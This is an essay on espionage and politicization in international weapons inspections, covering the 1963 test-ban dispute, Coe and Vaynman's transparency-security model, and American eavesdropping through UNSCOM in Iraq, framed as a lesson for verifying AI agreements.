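# Spying and politics in international inspections, and what they mean for trusting human auditors with AI secrets

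## What inspectors are trusted with and how that trust fails

International inspection lets people from outside a country examine its weapons sites, factories or records and judge whether its government is keeping an agreement. The inspectors usually work for an inspectorate, which employs or directs them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the ban on chemical weapons, and in the 1990s a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. The country under examination is the inspected state, and a government that relies on the results is a verifying state. More recently, researchers have asked whether states could check agreements on artificial intelligence in a similar way, for example in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).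 The difficulty in all of these cases is that a person who can see enough to judge compliance can usually see other things as well.

### Why a state lets inspectors in

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from the premise that arming is wasteful. The world's militaries spent about 2.2% of gross world product in 2016, and rivals could in principle have negotiated the same balance of power without the expense. But a promise to stop arming means little if either side could break it in secret. A government that means to keep its promise therefore has its own reason to admit inspectors, since inspection lets it show restraint and get lifted sanctions or a rival's restraint in return.

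What inspectors see depends on the agreement. Under the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, as Baker describes them, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. IAEA inspectors then measure the material, compare the buildings with the declared layout and keep the plants under surveillance. To find undeclared sites, the agency relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services. These tips are routine, and the worry is that inspectors will also pass information to the intelligence services.

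*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares who receives inspectors' findings. At the IAEA, findings go to a Board of Governors drawn from 35 member states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons involved no third party. Americans and Russians inspected each other's sites, and a joint commission of the two governments dealt with disputes in confidence.

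The IAEA and the OPCW, unlike the START inspectors, aim to act as trusted intermediaries. A trusted intermediary sees one party's secrets and tells others only whether that party is keeping its agreement. It promises the inspected state that it will keep those secrets, and it promises the verifying states that it will report any cheating. Each side has to trust the promise it cares about most, because the inspected state cannot monitor what inspectors disclose after they leave and the verifying states cannot enter the plant to check the report.

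Several safeguards are meant to ensure that these promises are kept. The mandate is the legal text that sets out what inspectors may look for and what others may do with the findings. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, such as a cover over an object, an escort or a fixed route through a building. Designation is an inspected state's acceptance of an inspector by name, and de-designation is its later withdrawal of that acceptance, which IAEA agreements make a legal right. Staffing is still difficult because few people outside governments have handled a nerve agent or a missile guidance system. Inspectorates have therefore often used seconded experts, inspectors whom a government lends to an international body and usually continues to pay.

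Even a scrupulous inspector picks up collateral information, which is anything she learns beyond what she needs to judge compliance. The CIA was already using the word "collateral" in 1951, when it estimated what each superpower would gain from a mutual count of armed forces. Its examples, which Coe and Vaynman quote in the online appendix to their article, include economic conditions, the quality of weapons and standards of training. The CIA expected the United States to gain relatively more collateral information because the Soviet Union was so closed, but it thought that detailed inspection of atomic research would heavily benefit the Soviet side.

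### The test-ban dispute of 1963

Fear of what inspectors might learn helped shape the first nuclear test-ban treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban since the late 1950s. Underground tests were the main obstacle because an explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain therefore wanted the right to send a team to the site of a suspicious tremor, while the Soviet Union held that such visits should be voluntary. Coe and Vaynman cite the Soviet view that compulsory visits would gather information irrelevant to the ban and so amount to espionage.

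The Soviet Union and the United States bargained for years over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet government offered three in August 1960, against the 20 the United States proposed, then withdrew the offer in November 1961 and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, at two or three a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States would accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, provided that they could confirm they had reached the right place and could move freely within a small designated area. This was an early form of managed access. Kennedy also conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, and said only that he believed the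 two governments would find some arrangement for such a case.

By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963) contains a joint letter from the president and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggesting a quota spread over several years to close the gap between three and seven. The letter also shows that the sides had not agreed how an inspection would run. Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the procedures, while the Western governments wanted most of the procedures settled first.

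On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer. According to *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, by the American negotiator Harriman, Khrushchev told him in the Kremlin that he would not agree to a single inspection and that he found American assurances about espionage hard to believe. He compared them to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, which is roughly the argument for escorting inspectors. Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

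At the same meeting he still accepted "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. He also proposed that each side let the other station inspectors at railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads to guard against surprise attack. When Harriman asked about missile bases, he said no. The pattern fits a government that would accept foreigners only where they could learn little.

It is harder to tell how sincere the fear was, because Khrushchev was speaking to adversaries and records of internal Soviet discussion are scarce. A top secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, gave as its main explanation for Soviet reluctance that access to territory might reveal targets for a strike on Soviet forces. American motives were mixed too. The same appendix reports that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it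 was confident that Moscow would refuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) retells the episode as a warning for agreements on AI, and adds that the figures of three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not technical findings. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no on-site inspections were needed, and left underground testing legal.

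### Spying and politicization

Khrushchev's cat stands for espionage through inspection, which is the use of inspectors, their equipment or their records to collect information for a state beyond what the mandate allows. Politicization is a different failure, in which an inspectorate's staffing, leadership, findings or reports are bent to a state's political aims, or are credibly believed to have been.

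An invented example shows how spying differs from political interference. An inspector visits a nuclear fuel plant, measures the uranium correctly and files an accurate report. On her way out she notes the position of an air-defence battery and describes it to her home government. That is espionage, but her report is still accurate. In a second version, she tells nobody about the battery, but her director withholds the report until after an important vote because the government that backed his appointment asked him to. No secret has leaked, but the director has failed the states that rely on the inspection by letting one government influence when they see the report.

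Belief belongs in the definition of politicization because governments act on what they think of a report, and even a sound finding settles little if nobody trusts the body that made it. This also gives an inspected state with something to hide a motive to allege bias. An accusation is evidence of a dispute, but showing that anyone distorted a finding takes more, such as a document, an admission or a witness with direct knowledge.

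Coe and Vaynman identify much the same two failures in third-party inspection. They argue that, in principle, an intermediary that reveals only whether a state is complying eliminates the problem. In practice, a state may doubt that the intermediary is impartial enough to report cheating, or fear that an adversary will penetrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM in Iraq.

Safeguards against spying can make political interference easier. If an inspected state may reject inspectors by name, it can keep out people it suspects of working for a foreign service, but it can also remove the most capable inspectors or shape the team by nationality.

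### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman formally model the dilemma with two governments. One might secretly arm, while the other monitors it and can respond to arming with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. A deal has to satisfy both governments.

The monitoring state needs inspection good enough to make cheating unattractive. In the simplest version, where it watches from outside, the condition is:

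δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the arming state puts at risk by cheating. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The state forfeits its reward if its programme succeeds, which happens with probability λ in any period and becomes obvious at once. If the programme has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability τ, and the state forfeits its reward then too. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the value of being armed (W) minus the value of being caught and punished (V), multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying (k). δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side, so there is a minimum level of monitoring that suffices, called the transparency requirement.

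When watching from outside falls short of that level, the arming state has to admit inspectors. They may learn where its defences are weak, and the more they learn, the better the monitoring state would do in a war. Past a certain point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by honouring the deal. The security requirement is that inspections stay short of that point. If they can do so and still provide enough monitoring, a range of inspection arrangements will work. Otherwise none will, even when both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be available and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

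The gap between the least access inspectors need and the most a state can safely allow depends heavily on what else is at the site. Inspectors must search more intrusively for a weapon that is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and each search is more dangerous if the site also houses other military secrets. A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because it would show how far stocks of war material had run down, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

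Coe and Vaynman find their clearest success in the negotiations over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. The later version gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted this, although the Americans understood that it might miss some violations.

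In the model, inspectors can miss cheating but cannot report cheating that never happened, an omission that matters for politicization. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, since a state might comply and be punished anyway. A state that thinks the inspectorate is biased against it expects to be punished even if it complies. Domestic politics can also change states' estimates of the risk. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to agreements, because states that had expected a rival to deceive them become willing to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

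### A worked illustration: one leak and the next inspectorate

A cruder sum shows how a single spying operation can damage inspectorates that had nothing to do with it. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a state accepts inspection only if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of inspection to that state, p is the probability it assigns to a leak, and L is the loss a leak would cause. Let B be 10 and L be 100. The state will agree as long as it puts p below 10%.

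It cannot observe p directly, so it has to guess what inspectorates are like. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that they keep intelligence services out and a 10% chance that the services get in. If the risk of a leak is 1% in the first case and 25% in the second, its overall estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25%, or 3.4%. The expected loss is then 3.4 against a benefit of 10, so it can let the inspectors in.

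Then a newspaper exposes a spying operation inside an inspection team. By Bayes' rule, the state should now put the chance that intelligence services get in at (0.1 × 25%) ÷ 3.4%, or about 74%. Its estimate of the chance of spying at the next inspection rises to roughly 19% and its expected loss to 19, so it refuses the inspection, even though the next inspectorate may have no spies. If the state sees that inspectorate as a separate body with different staff and rules, it will be less suspicious, but it has no reason to drop its suspicion entirely.

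Spying raises p only if it is exposed. An intelligence service that uses inspectors as cover benefits immediately, and if the operation becomes known, much of the harm falls on later inspectorates and the states that depend on them. With p at its new level, negotiators would have to roughly halve L, for instance through managed access, or nearly double B to win back the refusing state. Politicization lowers B, because a state gains less from admitting inspectors if it expects a false accusation or if the verifying states will ignore a clean report.

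The formula has several flaws. Some exposure is certain, but the formula treats leaks as a matter of chance. Even the most honest inspector would have seen the Admiralty's empty stores. A foreign intelligence service also has most reason to spy where the secrets are worth most, so p and L are not separate, as the formula assumes. And a ruler who thinks a leak could get him killed may not weigh that loss against trade and sanctions relief at all.

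The largest omission is the punishment for refusing inspection. If that punishment is R, the state should accept whenever B + R exceeds p × L. With R at 15, the state in the example lets the inspectors in after the scandal (25 against 19), even though it still believes there is nearly one chance in five of a leak. Its consent then doesn't show that it trusts the inspectors, and it has good reason to obstruct the visits it fears most.

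Iraq behaved this way under sanctions and the threat of force. Coe and Vaynman, citing work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found none. It concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

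Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. That seems too confident. They themselves say Washington was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam throughout the period, so he had reason to doubt that a clean report would protect him. Their narrower point is better supported. A government may turn inspectors away from a building because it is hiding weapons or because it fears assassination, so a verifying state can infer little from the refusal alone.

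## UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998: inspections used for American eavesdropping

For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In January 1999, American officials admitted that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the forces guarding Saddam Hussein. In March the Washington Post reported a second operation, against the ordinary Iraqi military. UNSCOM's leaders had approved the first operation, at least in its original form, but they denied knowing about the second, and the White House would not discuss it.

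### An inspectorate without its own intelligence service

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM under Resolution 687 in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and kept economic sanctions in force until it did. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, and the UN secretary-general had no control over its operations. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, was its first head. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he described his task as setting up the organisation, recruiting its people and working out what the resolution required them to do. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded him in July 1997.

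The job was supposed to take about a year. Iraq would declare its weapons, and inspectors would tag and destroy them. Instead, Iraq hid a large part of them from the start. Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) describes two of the first confrontations. David Kay, an American team leader, arrived unannounced at a military base at Abu Ghraib. The commander refused him entry but let some of his team climb a water tower just inside the gate, where they saw trucks leaving at the back. The inspectors chased the trucks, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and the team got photographs of calutrons, large magnets that can enrich uranium. In September 1991 Kay's team found an archive of nuclear weapons plans in a Baghdad government building. When the inspectors refused to surrender their film, Iraqi guards kept them in the car park for four days.

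In the same year, American team leaders reported directly to Washington until Ekeus stopped it. Their loyalties were understandably divided, because they worked for UNSCOM only while a mission lasted, and the threat of American force had got Kay's team out of the car park. Ekeus still needed people on loan from governments after he stopped the reporting.

Butler explained how governments lent experts to UNSCOM in an interview for the same programme, Frontline's *Richard Butler*. UNSCOM would tell a range of governments that it needed, say, a biologist or two chemists, and choose from the people they offered. Some 40 or 50 countries helped. Many of the experts came from defence ministries, weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies, because that is where people who know how to build missiles work. Each expert signed an agreement not to pass on what they learned.

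UNSCOM came to depend more on governments after a failure in July 1992. Inspectors acting on a tip about a hidden archive surrounded Iraq's agriculture ministry, but the Iraqis would not let them in. The team waited outside for days while crowds pelted its cars, and withdrew after someone tried to stab an inspector through a window. The Security Council did nothing. When a team entered some weeks later, the documents were gone. Scott Ritter, who took part, says in a second interview, Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, that the episode convinced UNSCOM it had to change its methods.

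Ritter matters to nearly every part of this story, as a planner, witness and accuser. He joined UNSCOM in September 1991, just after leaving the US Marine Corps, where he was an intelligence officer, he said in an interview (Sutterlin 1998, *Scott Ritter*). His first job was to help create an Information Assessment Unit, which he regarded as Ekeus's polite name for an intelligence section. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, but the UN had nobody who could interpret its photographs. Ritter found the CIA's analysis inadequate, so he took the photographs to Israel, with Ekeus's approval and written American consent. Analysts there could often add who worked in a building or what cargo had gone into it.

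Ritter thinks UNSCOM would have run out of information by the end of 1995 without this help. In return, the Israelis got to see American imagery of Iraq. So one of Iraq's chief enemies was helping UNSCOM decide where to look and learning from the exchange, and everyone involved knew except Iraq. Kay later called UNSCOM's reliance on intelligence agencies a "bargain with the devil". He thought that the longer it lasted, the more those agencies would feel bound to use the access for their own missions.

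### Shake the Tree

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had once overseen the forces that guarded Saddam, defected to Jordan. He said that Iraq's leaders had ordered officials to hide information about the weapons programmes, and that they had destroyed many files. Inspectors then went to Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq had insisted had no military purpose, found equipment for producing anthrax and blew up the plant. Ritter had been preparing a campaign of more aggressive inspections, which he called Shake the Tree, since 1994, and the defection gave Ekeus the political cover to approve it.

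Each inspection was meant both to find weapons and to provoke Iraqi officials into revealing how their concealment system worked. A team arrived without warning at a sensitive site, and officials hurried to protect whatever they were hiding. A U-2 photographed the vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors on the ground recorded radio traffic. A group of CIA officers, led by a man from the agency's covert action branch whom Ritter calls "Moe Dobbs", helped plan the inspections. Ritter says that Ekeus knew where these people came from and that the two of them did not discuss it.

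The fullest account of the eavesdropping is a Washington Post article by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman from 8 January 1999, which draws on American and UN officials. Klevnas later copied it to a discussion list on Iraq sanctions (*Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*). During a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for shop-bought radio scanners and digital recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved what he called "special collection missions" in 1996, and inspectors soon mapped the frequencies that Iraq's security forces used. They intercepted messages including warnings to weapons facilities that a team was on its way.

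But the warnings were in code, and UNSCOM could not decode them. Inspectors had the recordings carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The transcripts came back after the inspection was over, so they showed how Iraq hid things but did not help anyone catch it doing so. The origin of the scanners is also uncertain. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), a Boston Globe article published two days earlier, cited sources who said the Americans supplied them.

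The Special Security Organization guarded both Saddam and the weapons, and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for weapons would also hear about the president's guards. Ekeus says he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam. Ritter told Lynch that when his team came across anything bearing on Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But the recordings had already gone to three governments, so discarding UNSCOM's copies did not remove those in Washington or Tel Aviv.

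Ekeus had trouble getting even UNSCOM's share of the intelligence. In September 1996 he gave the director of the CIA, John Deutch, a memo that Gellman (1999) quoted in the Washington Post. Ekeus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three special collection missions since January and had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions". The memo is the best evidence about Shake the Tree because the man in charge of UNSCOM wrote it to the agency concerned, more than two years before the affair became a public quarrel. It shows that UNSCOM helped gather the intelligence and that the United States was withholding the results, but it doesn't show what Washington did with them.

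### The American takeover of 1998

In March 1998 the United States took over the listening. Automated monitors replaced the portable scanners and followed the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. They sent what they picked up through a satellite link in a nearby country to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation. Officials confirmed this to Lippman and Gellman, and said the United States gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to its work and kept the rest. The rest included material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government.

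The reason for the change is disputed. American officials said that Ekeus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq caught them carrying scanners. Ritter said that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so it could have the system to itself. Both accounts may be partly right, since the fixed equipment spared inspectors a real danger and also left the NSA as the only agency holding the intelligence it collected.

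UNSCOM got less from the NSA, which sent partial transcripts, than it had from Israel's eavesdropping service, Unit 8200, which had returned complete ones. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the NSA's transcripts. Some UNSCOM officials suspected that the NSA was withholding or delaying material to avoid revealing how much it could hear. The Americans eventually made a considerable concession and arranged for UNSCOM staff to see raw intercepts at Fort Meade, but the visit could not show them what the agency recorded on other days.

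When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he accused the United States of cutting off crucial intelligence to UNSCOM. He later told Lynch that the Americans had given UNSCOM no briefings from the new system before he resigned. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because he was married to a Russian and partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. He was in a poor position to know what Butler and Duelfer were receiving, so his complaint does not show that UNSCOM got nothing.

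In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, a Village Voice article by Vest and Madsen (1999), Ritter says that Washington wanted foreigners with American security clearances to run the equipment. By his account, British staff left after the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data, and an Australian specialist replaced them in July 1998. Within weeks the Australian told Ritter that he was handling a huge volume of data, was getting no response about its value, and thought the work went beyond what UNSCOM was supposed to do. Vest and Madsen found a former senior American intelligence official who considered such an arrangement probable, but Ritter is the only source for the conversation. Much of the rest of the article, including its identification of the secret unit behind the operation, is informed guesswork.

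American officials defended the whole operation as assistance to UNSCOM and described the intelligence Washington gained as a bonus. This defense is somewhat persuasive for the hand-carried scanners of 1996 and 1997, because UNSCOM devised the missions and an inspector listening to a radio network could not choose to hear only part of it. It is much less persuasive for 1998, when Washington chose the frequencies, did all the decoding and decided what UNSCOM could read. That looks like using inspections for espionage, even if the equipment was also helping to find weapons.

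### Antennas in the camera relays

The second operation used UNSCOM's cameras, which monitored more than 300 sites where Iraq might have resumed forbidden work. At first the cameras recorded on tape, and someone had to drive out regularly to change the tapes and batteries. UNSCOM wanted live images, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays, which began carrying the images to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters in March 1996.

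On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the technicians who installed and maintained the relays were American intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the equipment, which intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. CBS News' same-day summary, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, says the Post also reported that the agents had rigged UNSCOM's office space and that at least two other technicians, whom Washington had lent to run the camera system, were CIA employees.

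Unlike Shake the Tree, this operation was unknown to UNSCOM and was meant to collect information unrelated to banned weapons, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, an article in the journal Arms Control Today. An American official could defend the scanners by saying that the people hiding Iraq's weapons were also Saddam's bodyguards, but that defense would not apply to intercepting a tank battalion's radio traffic.

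The advantages of a separate channel have to be inferred, but they are fairly clear. In 1996 Britain and Israel were also handling the scanner recordings, and UNSCOM had a claim to the results. The hidden antennas covered a much larger part of Iraq's forces, and American intelligence did not have to share what it collected from them. The risk was that someone would find out. A retired CIA officer told Vest and Madsen, with evident doubt, that he hoped the intelligence had been worth losing the outside world's only disarmament access to Iraq.

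The hidden antennas are well reported but officially unconfirmed. The Post cited documents and unnamed government employees. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly on the report. David Leavy, a White House spokesman, acknowledged intelligence gathering in general and insisted that all of it was to support UNSCOM, but would not address whether any of it had been hidden from UNSCOM. Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, said that he had no direct knowledge of spying, and Butler and Ekeus also denied knowing of the operation. Their denials do not count against the report, which also describes them as unaware of the operation.

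Ekeus later spoke as if the operation had taken place. On Frontline he called it "a fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it and hoped that nobody would do it again. Butler was more guarded. He said that if it had happened it was wrong, because it endangered UNSCOM's ability to tell the world that its purpose was disarmament. He said he had approved gifts of people and technology to get through Iraq's deception, but had rejected some ideas that came too close to being improper. He could not say whether others had been using UNSCOM without his knowledge, because "I can't know what I don't know".

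That candid answer is also an admission of weakness. The commission could not build its own relays, so it was badly placed to inspect them, and a head who vets only what governments tell him about will miss anything they leave out. Someone inside may have noticed. Ritter told Frontline that he once came across suspicious activity on behalf of the United States and took it to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer replied that he could not talk about it and that Ritter should stop digging because the FBI would treat the matter as espionage. This account also rests on Ritter's word alone, and it cannot be tied to the antennas because he did not say what the activity was.

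### What officials admitted in January and March 1999

The Washington Post had put together much of the scanner story by the autumn of 1998. In October it published an outline, leaving out the sources and methods at the government's request. On 6 January 1999 Gellman reported that, according to confidants of Annan, the Secretary-General had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop, and believed Washington had used this to penetrate the apparatus protecting Saddam. Lynch's Boston Globe article appeared the same day.

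Readers had good reason to be wary of these first reports, because the leak about spying was itself a small case of politicization, a move in a fight over who should lead the inspectorate. Some of Annan's own advisers admitted to Gellman that the secretary-general was trying to push Butler to resign, in favour of someone Iraq and its defenders on the Council might accept. Russia and China also wanted Butler gone. One adviser said Annan would like to see the news media report the affair. After letting unnamed aides make his views known, Annan had his spokesman announce that he had no evidence of any kind that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence.

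The US government first denied a narrower charge than the newspapers had made. James Rubin, the State Department spokesman, said that to his understanding the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this wording did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but produced results useful for other things.

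By the next day officials were confirming such an operation to Lippman and Gellman, and they described the scanners, the takeover and the material that Washington kept. The New York Times went further on 7 January. It reported unnamed American officials as saying that spies had worked undercover on inspection teams and had gained a protected presence in Baghdad, a passage Solomon later quoted in *War and Forgetfulness*. Other officials insisted to the Post that no American on a team reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels, which was false if the March report about the camera technicians is right.

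The officials added that the material Washington had kept was of little value in its campaign against Saddam's government. Two months later, Leavy said that no intelligence gathered in support of UNSCOM had been used for regime change. Both statements could be true if analysts reviewed the intercepts for that purpose and found nothing worth using. But they could hardly have judged the material's value to the campaign without considering using it there.

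Butler's denials were broader and fit the record less well. "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not", he told reporters, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He told Lynch it was completely false that he had handed the eavesdropping to the Americans to operate within UNSCOM. Within two days, American officials said that the United States had controlled the system since the previous March and that Butler was one of only two people at UNSCOM who received its output. He may have meant that he had accepted help only for disarmament, as he said when he chose his words more carefully, but his denial is not credible as a description of who ran the operation.

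In an exchange reprinted in Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999), a reporter asked Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, where he drew the line between spying and gathering information. "I don't. There's no need to," he replied, because UNSCOM was a disarmament agency and not a spy agency. UNSCOM's own people did draw a line. For Ritter, the same technique was lawful inspection as long as Ekeus controlled it and UNSCOM alone benefited, but not once a government took control. Shake the Tree began to fail that test as soon as the CIA withheld the first recordings.

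### The coup attempt and the bombing

Ritter made more serious charges in his book *Endgame*, published in the spring of 1999. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999), a New York Times report on the book, says he wrote that the CIA began placing its people among the inspectors a year after the Gulf War and that the teams had included paramilitary operatives. He also wrote that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team in June 1996, when an attempted coup against Saddam failed. The team was concentrating on Special Republican Guard sites, and some of the plotters belonged to the units it was trying to inspect. In an extract quoted by Inter Press Service, Ritter called this "a strong set of coincidences", but he showed no clear link, so it remains an allegation that the inspection served the coup.

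Even without proof, Saddam's government had reason to connect the inspections with the coup plot. Vest and Madsen cite a book by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, who found that Iraqi counterintelligence had captured one of the plotters' CIA communications devices months before the coup and used it to tell the CIA that the Iraqis had arrested all its people. So in the summer of 1996, Iraqi security officers knew the CIA was trying to overthrow Saddam while inspection teams that included CIA staff were demanding entry to his guards' barracks. This fits Coe and Vaynman's point that a ruler may block inspectors because he fears for his life.

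The other allegation is that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM helped select targets for Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of 16–19 December 1998. Ritter says that American briefers showed a photograph of Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit that nobody had known about until his team found them. Bombs had hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and Ritter concludes that the targeting must have used his team's work. Lynch noted that the targets included several institutions under UNSCOM scrutiny and the home of the man who ran both the concealment system and Saddam's security, but left open whether the intercepts had guided the choice. According to Hamre's summary, the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in the New Yorker that information collected through UNSCOM had helped the Americans target Saddam himself.

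The claim became more definite as others repeated it. Lynch had said only that it was unclear whether the information had helped Washington choose its targets, but Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that, according to the newspaper reports of 6 January, it had. Butler strongly doubted this, arguing that the Pentagon had many sources and would not rely on one. His argument is a reason to doubt that UNSCOM was the only source, but a weaker reason to doubt that its findings were one source among many. That seems quite likely, given that inspectors went home and talked, though no document or admission shows it.

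Ritter's reliability matters to this whole account. He saw more of the scanner operation than almost anyone, and American officials confirmed its outline, including the takeover. But he was in a bitter dispute with his former employers and with Washington, and he says he revealed intelligence matters only after the Pentagon leaked word of an FBI investigation into his dealings with Israel. Butler complained that Ritter gave four or five incompatible explanations for UNSCOM's fall. As an example of plain error, Butler cited a meeting in Bahrain with Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, which he said never took place, although Ritter had based part of his story on it.

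Ritter's thesis grew over time. In August 1998 he accused Washington of failing to back tough inspections. By 2005 he had published *Iraq Confidential*, a memoir whose subtitle refers to an "intelligence conspiracy" to undermine the UN and overthrow Saddam, and Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) introduced it as an account of CIA sabotage. It seems sensible to trust him on what he did and saw, but to treat his explanation of its purpose as an argument.

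### Who else was listening

Iraq also spied on UNSCOM. Inspectors told their Iraqi escorts when to turn up but not where they were going, yet Butler says the escorts' behaviour made it obvious on too many mornings that they already knew. The site would then be clean by the time the team arrived. UNSCOM assumed, with some evidence, that Iraq was trying to hear its conversations and read its papers, though Butler said he did not know how far the attempts had succeeded. UN officials also told Lynch they suspected Iraqi officials assigned to the United Nations of passing on inspectors' movements. These claims come from UNSCOM's side, but finding clean sites on unannounced visits is consistent with Iraq having a good source inside.

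The evidence against other governments is thinner. Vest and Madsen state that France and Russia, which hoped to do business with Iraq, used inspectors as spies for their own ends, but they cite no source. Butler's remarks about seconded experts are stronger evidence, because he had every reason to protect UNSCOM's reputation. Ekeus had made inspectors sign a pledge never to reveal their findings to their own governments. Asked whether inspectors did so anyway once they had gone home, Butler said "of course they would", whether they were Russian, French or American. He also thought inspectors had behaved honourably on the whole and that UNSCOM leaked less than most of the governments that sent them.

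So the head of the inspectorate assumed that its main protection against espionage did not work as written. He seems to have accepted debriefing as a condition of getting expert staff. But a debriefed inspector can reveal only what one person saw and remembers, while the antennas recorded for as long as they had power.

### Did Iraqi obstruction make it necessary?

American officials, Butler and Kay all argued in defence that Iraq had built a system for deceiving the inspectors, who would have found very little if they had relied on its declarations. Much of this is right. Kay doubted he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. In late 1995 an Israeli tip led divers hired by UNSCOM to dozens of Russian missile gyroscopes at the bottom of the Tigris. In 1997 an inspector, Diane Seaman, caught two officials carrying briefcases away from a laboratory, and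 found papers on biological work under the letterhead of the Special Security Organization.

But these successes came from information that governments gave to UNSCOM, or from an inspector who went up the back stairs, so they do not show that UNSCOM had to do the eavesdropping itself. The case for that is weaker because the intercepts arrived too late to guide a search, though UNSCOM did learn from them how the concealment worked. Ekeus may have had decent grounds to try it in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group's findings suggest there was less to find than he thought, but no one outside Iraq could have known that.

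Iraqi deception may explain why inspectors recorded a security officer's radio, but it does not explain why the CIA withheld the recordings from UNSCOM or why hidden antennas were, as reported, collecting intelligence on the Iraqi army. Iraq still bears some of the blame, as the officials said, because it put its weapons in the care of the president's bodyguard. But Washington could still have told Ekeus what it was retaining, and it did not need to deceive him about the relays.

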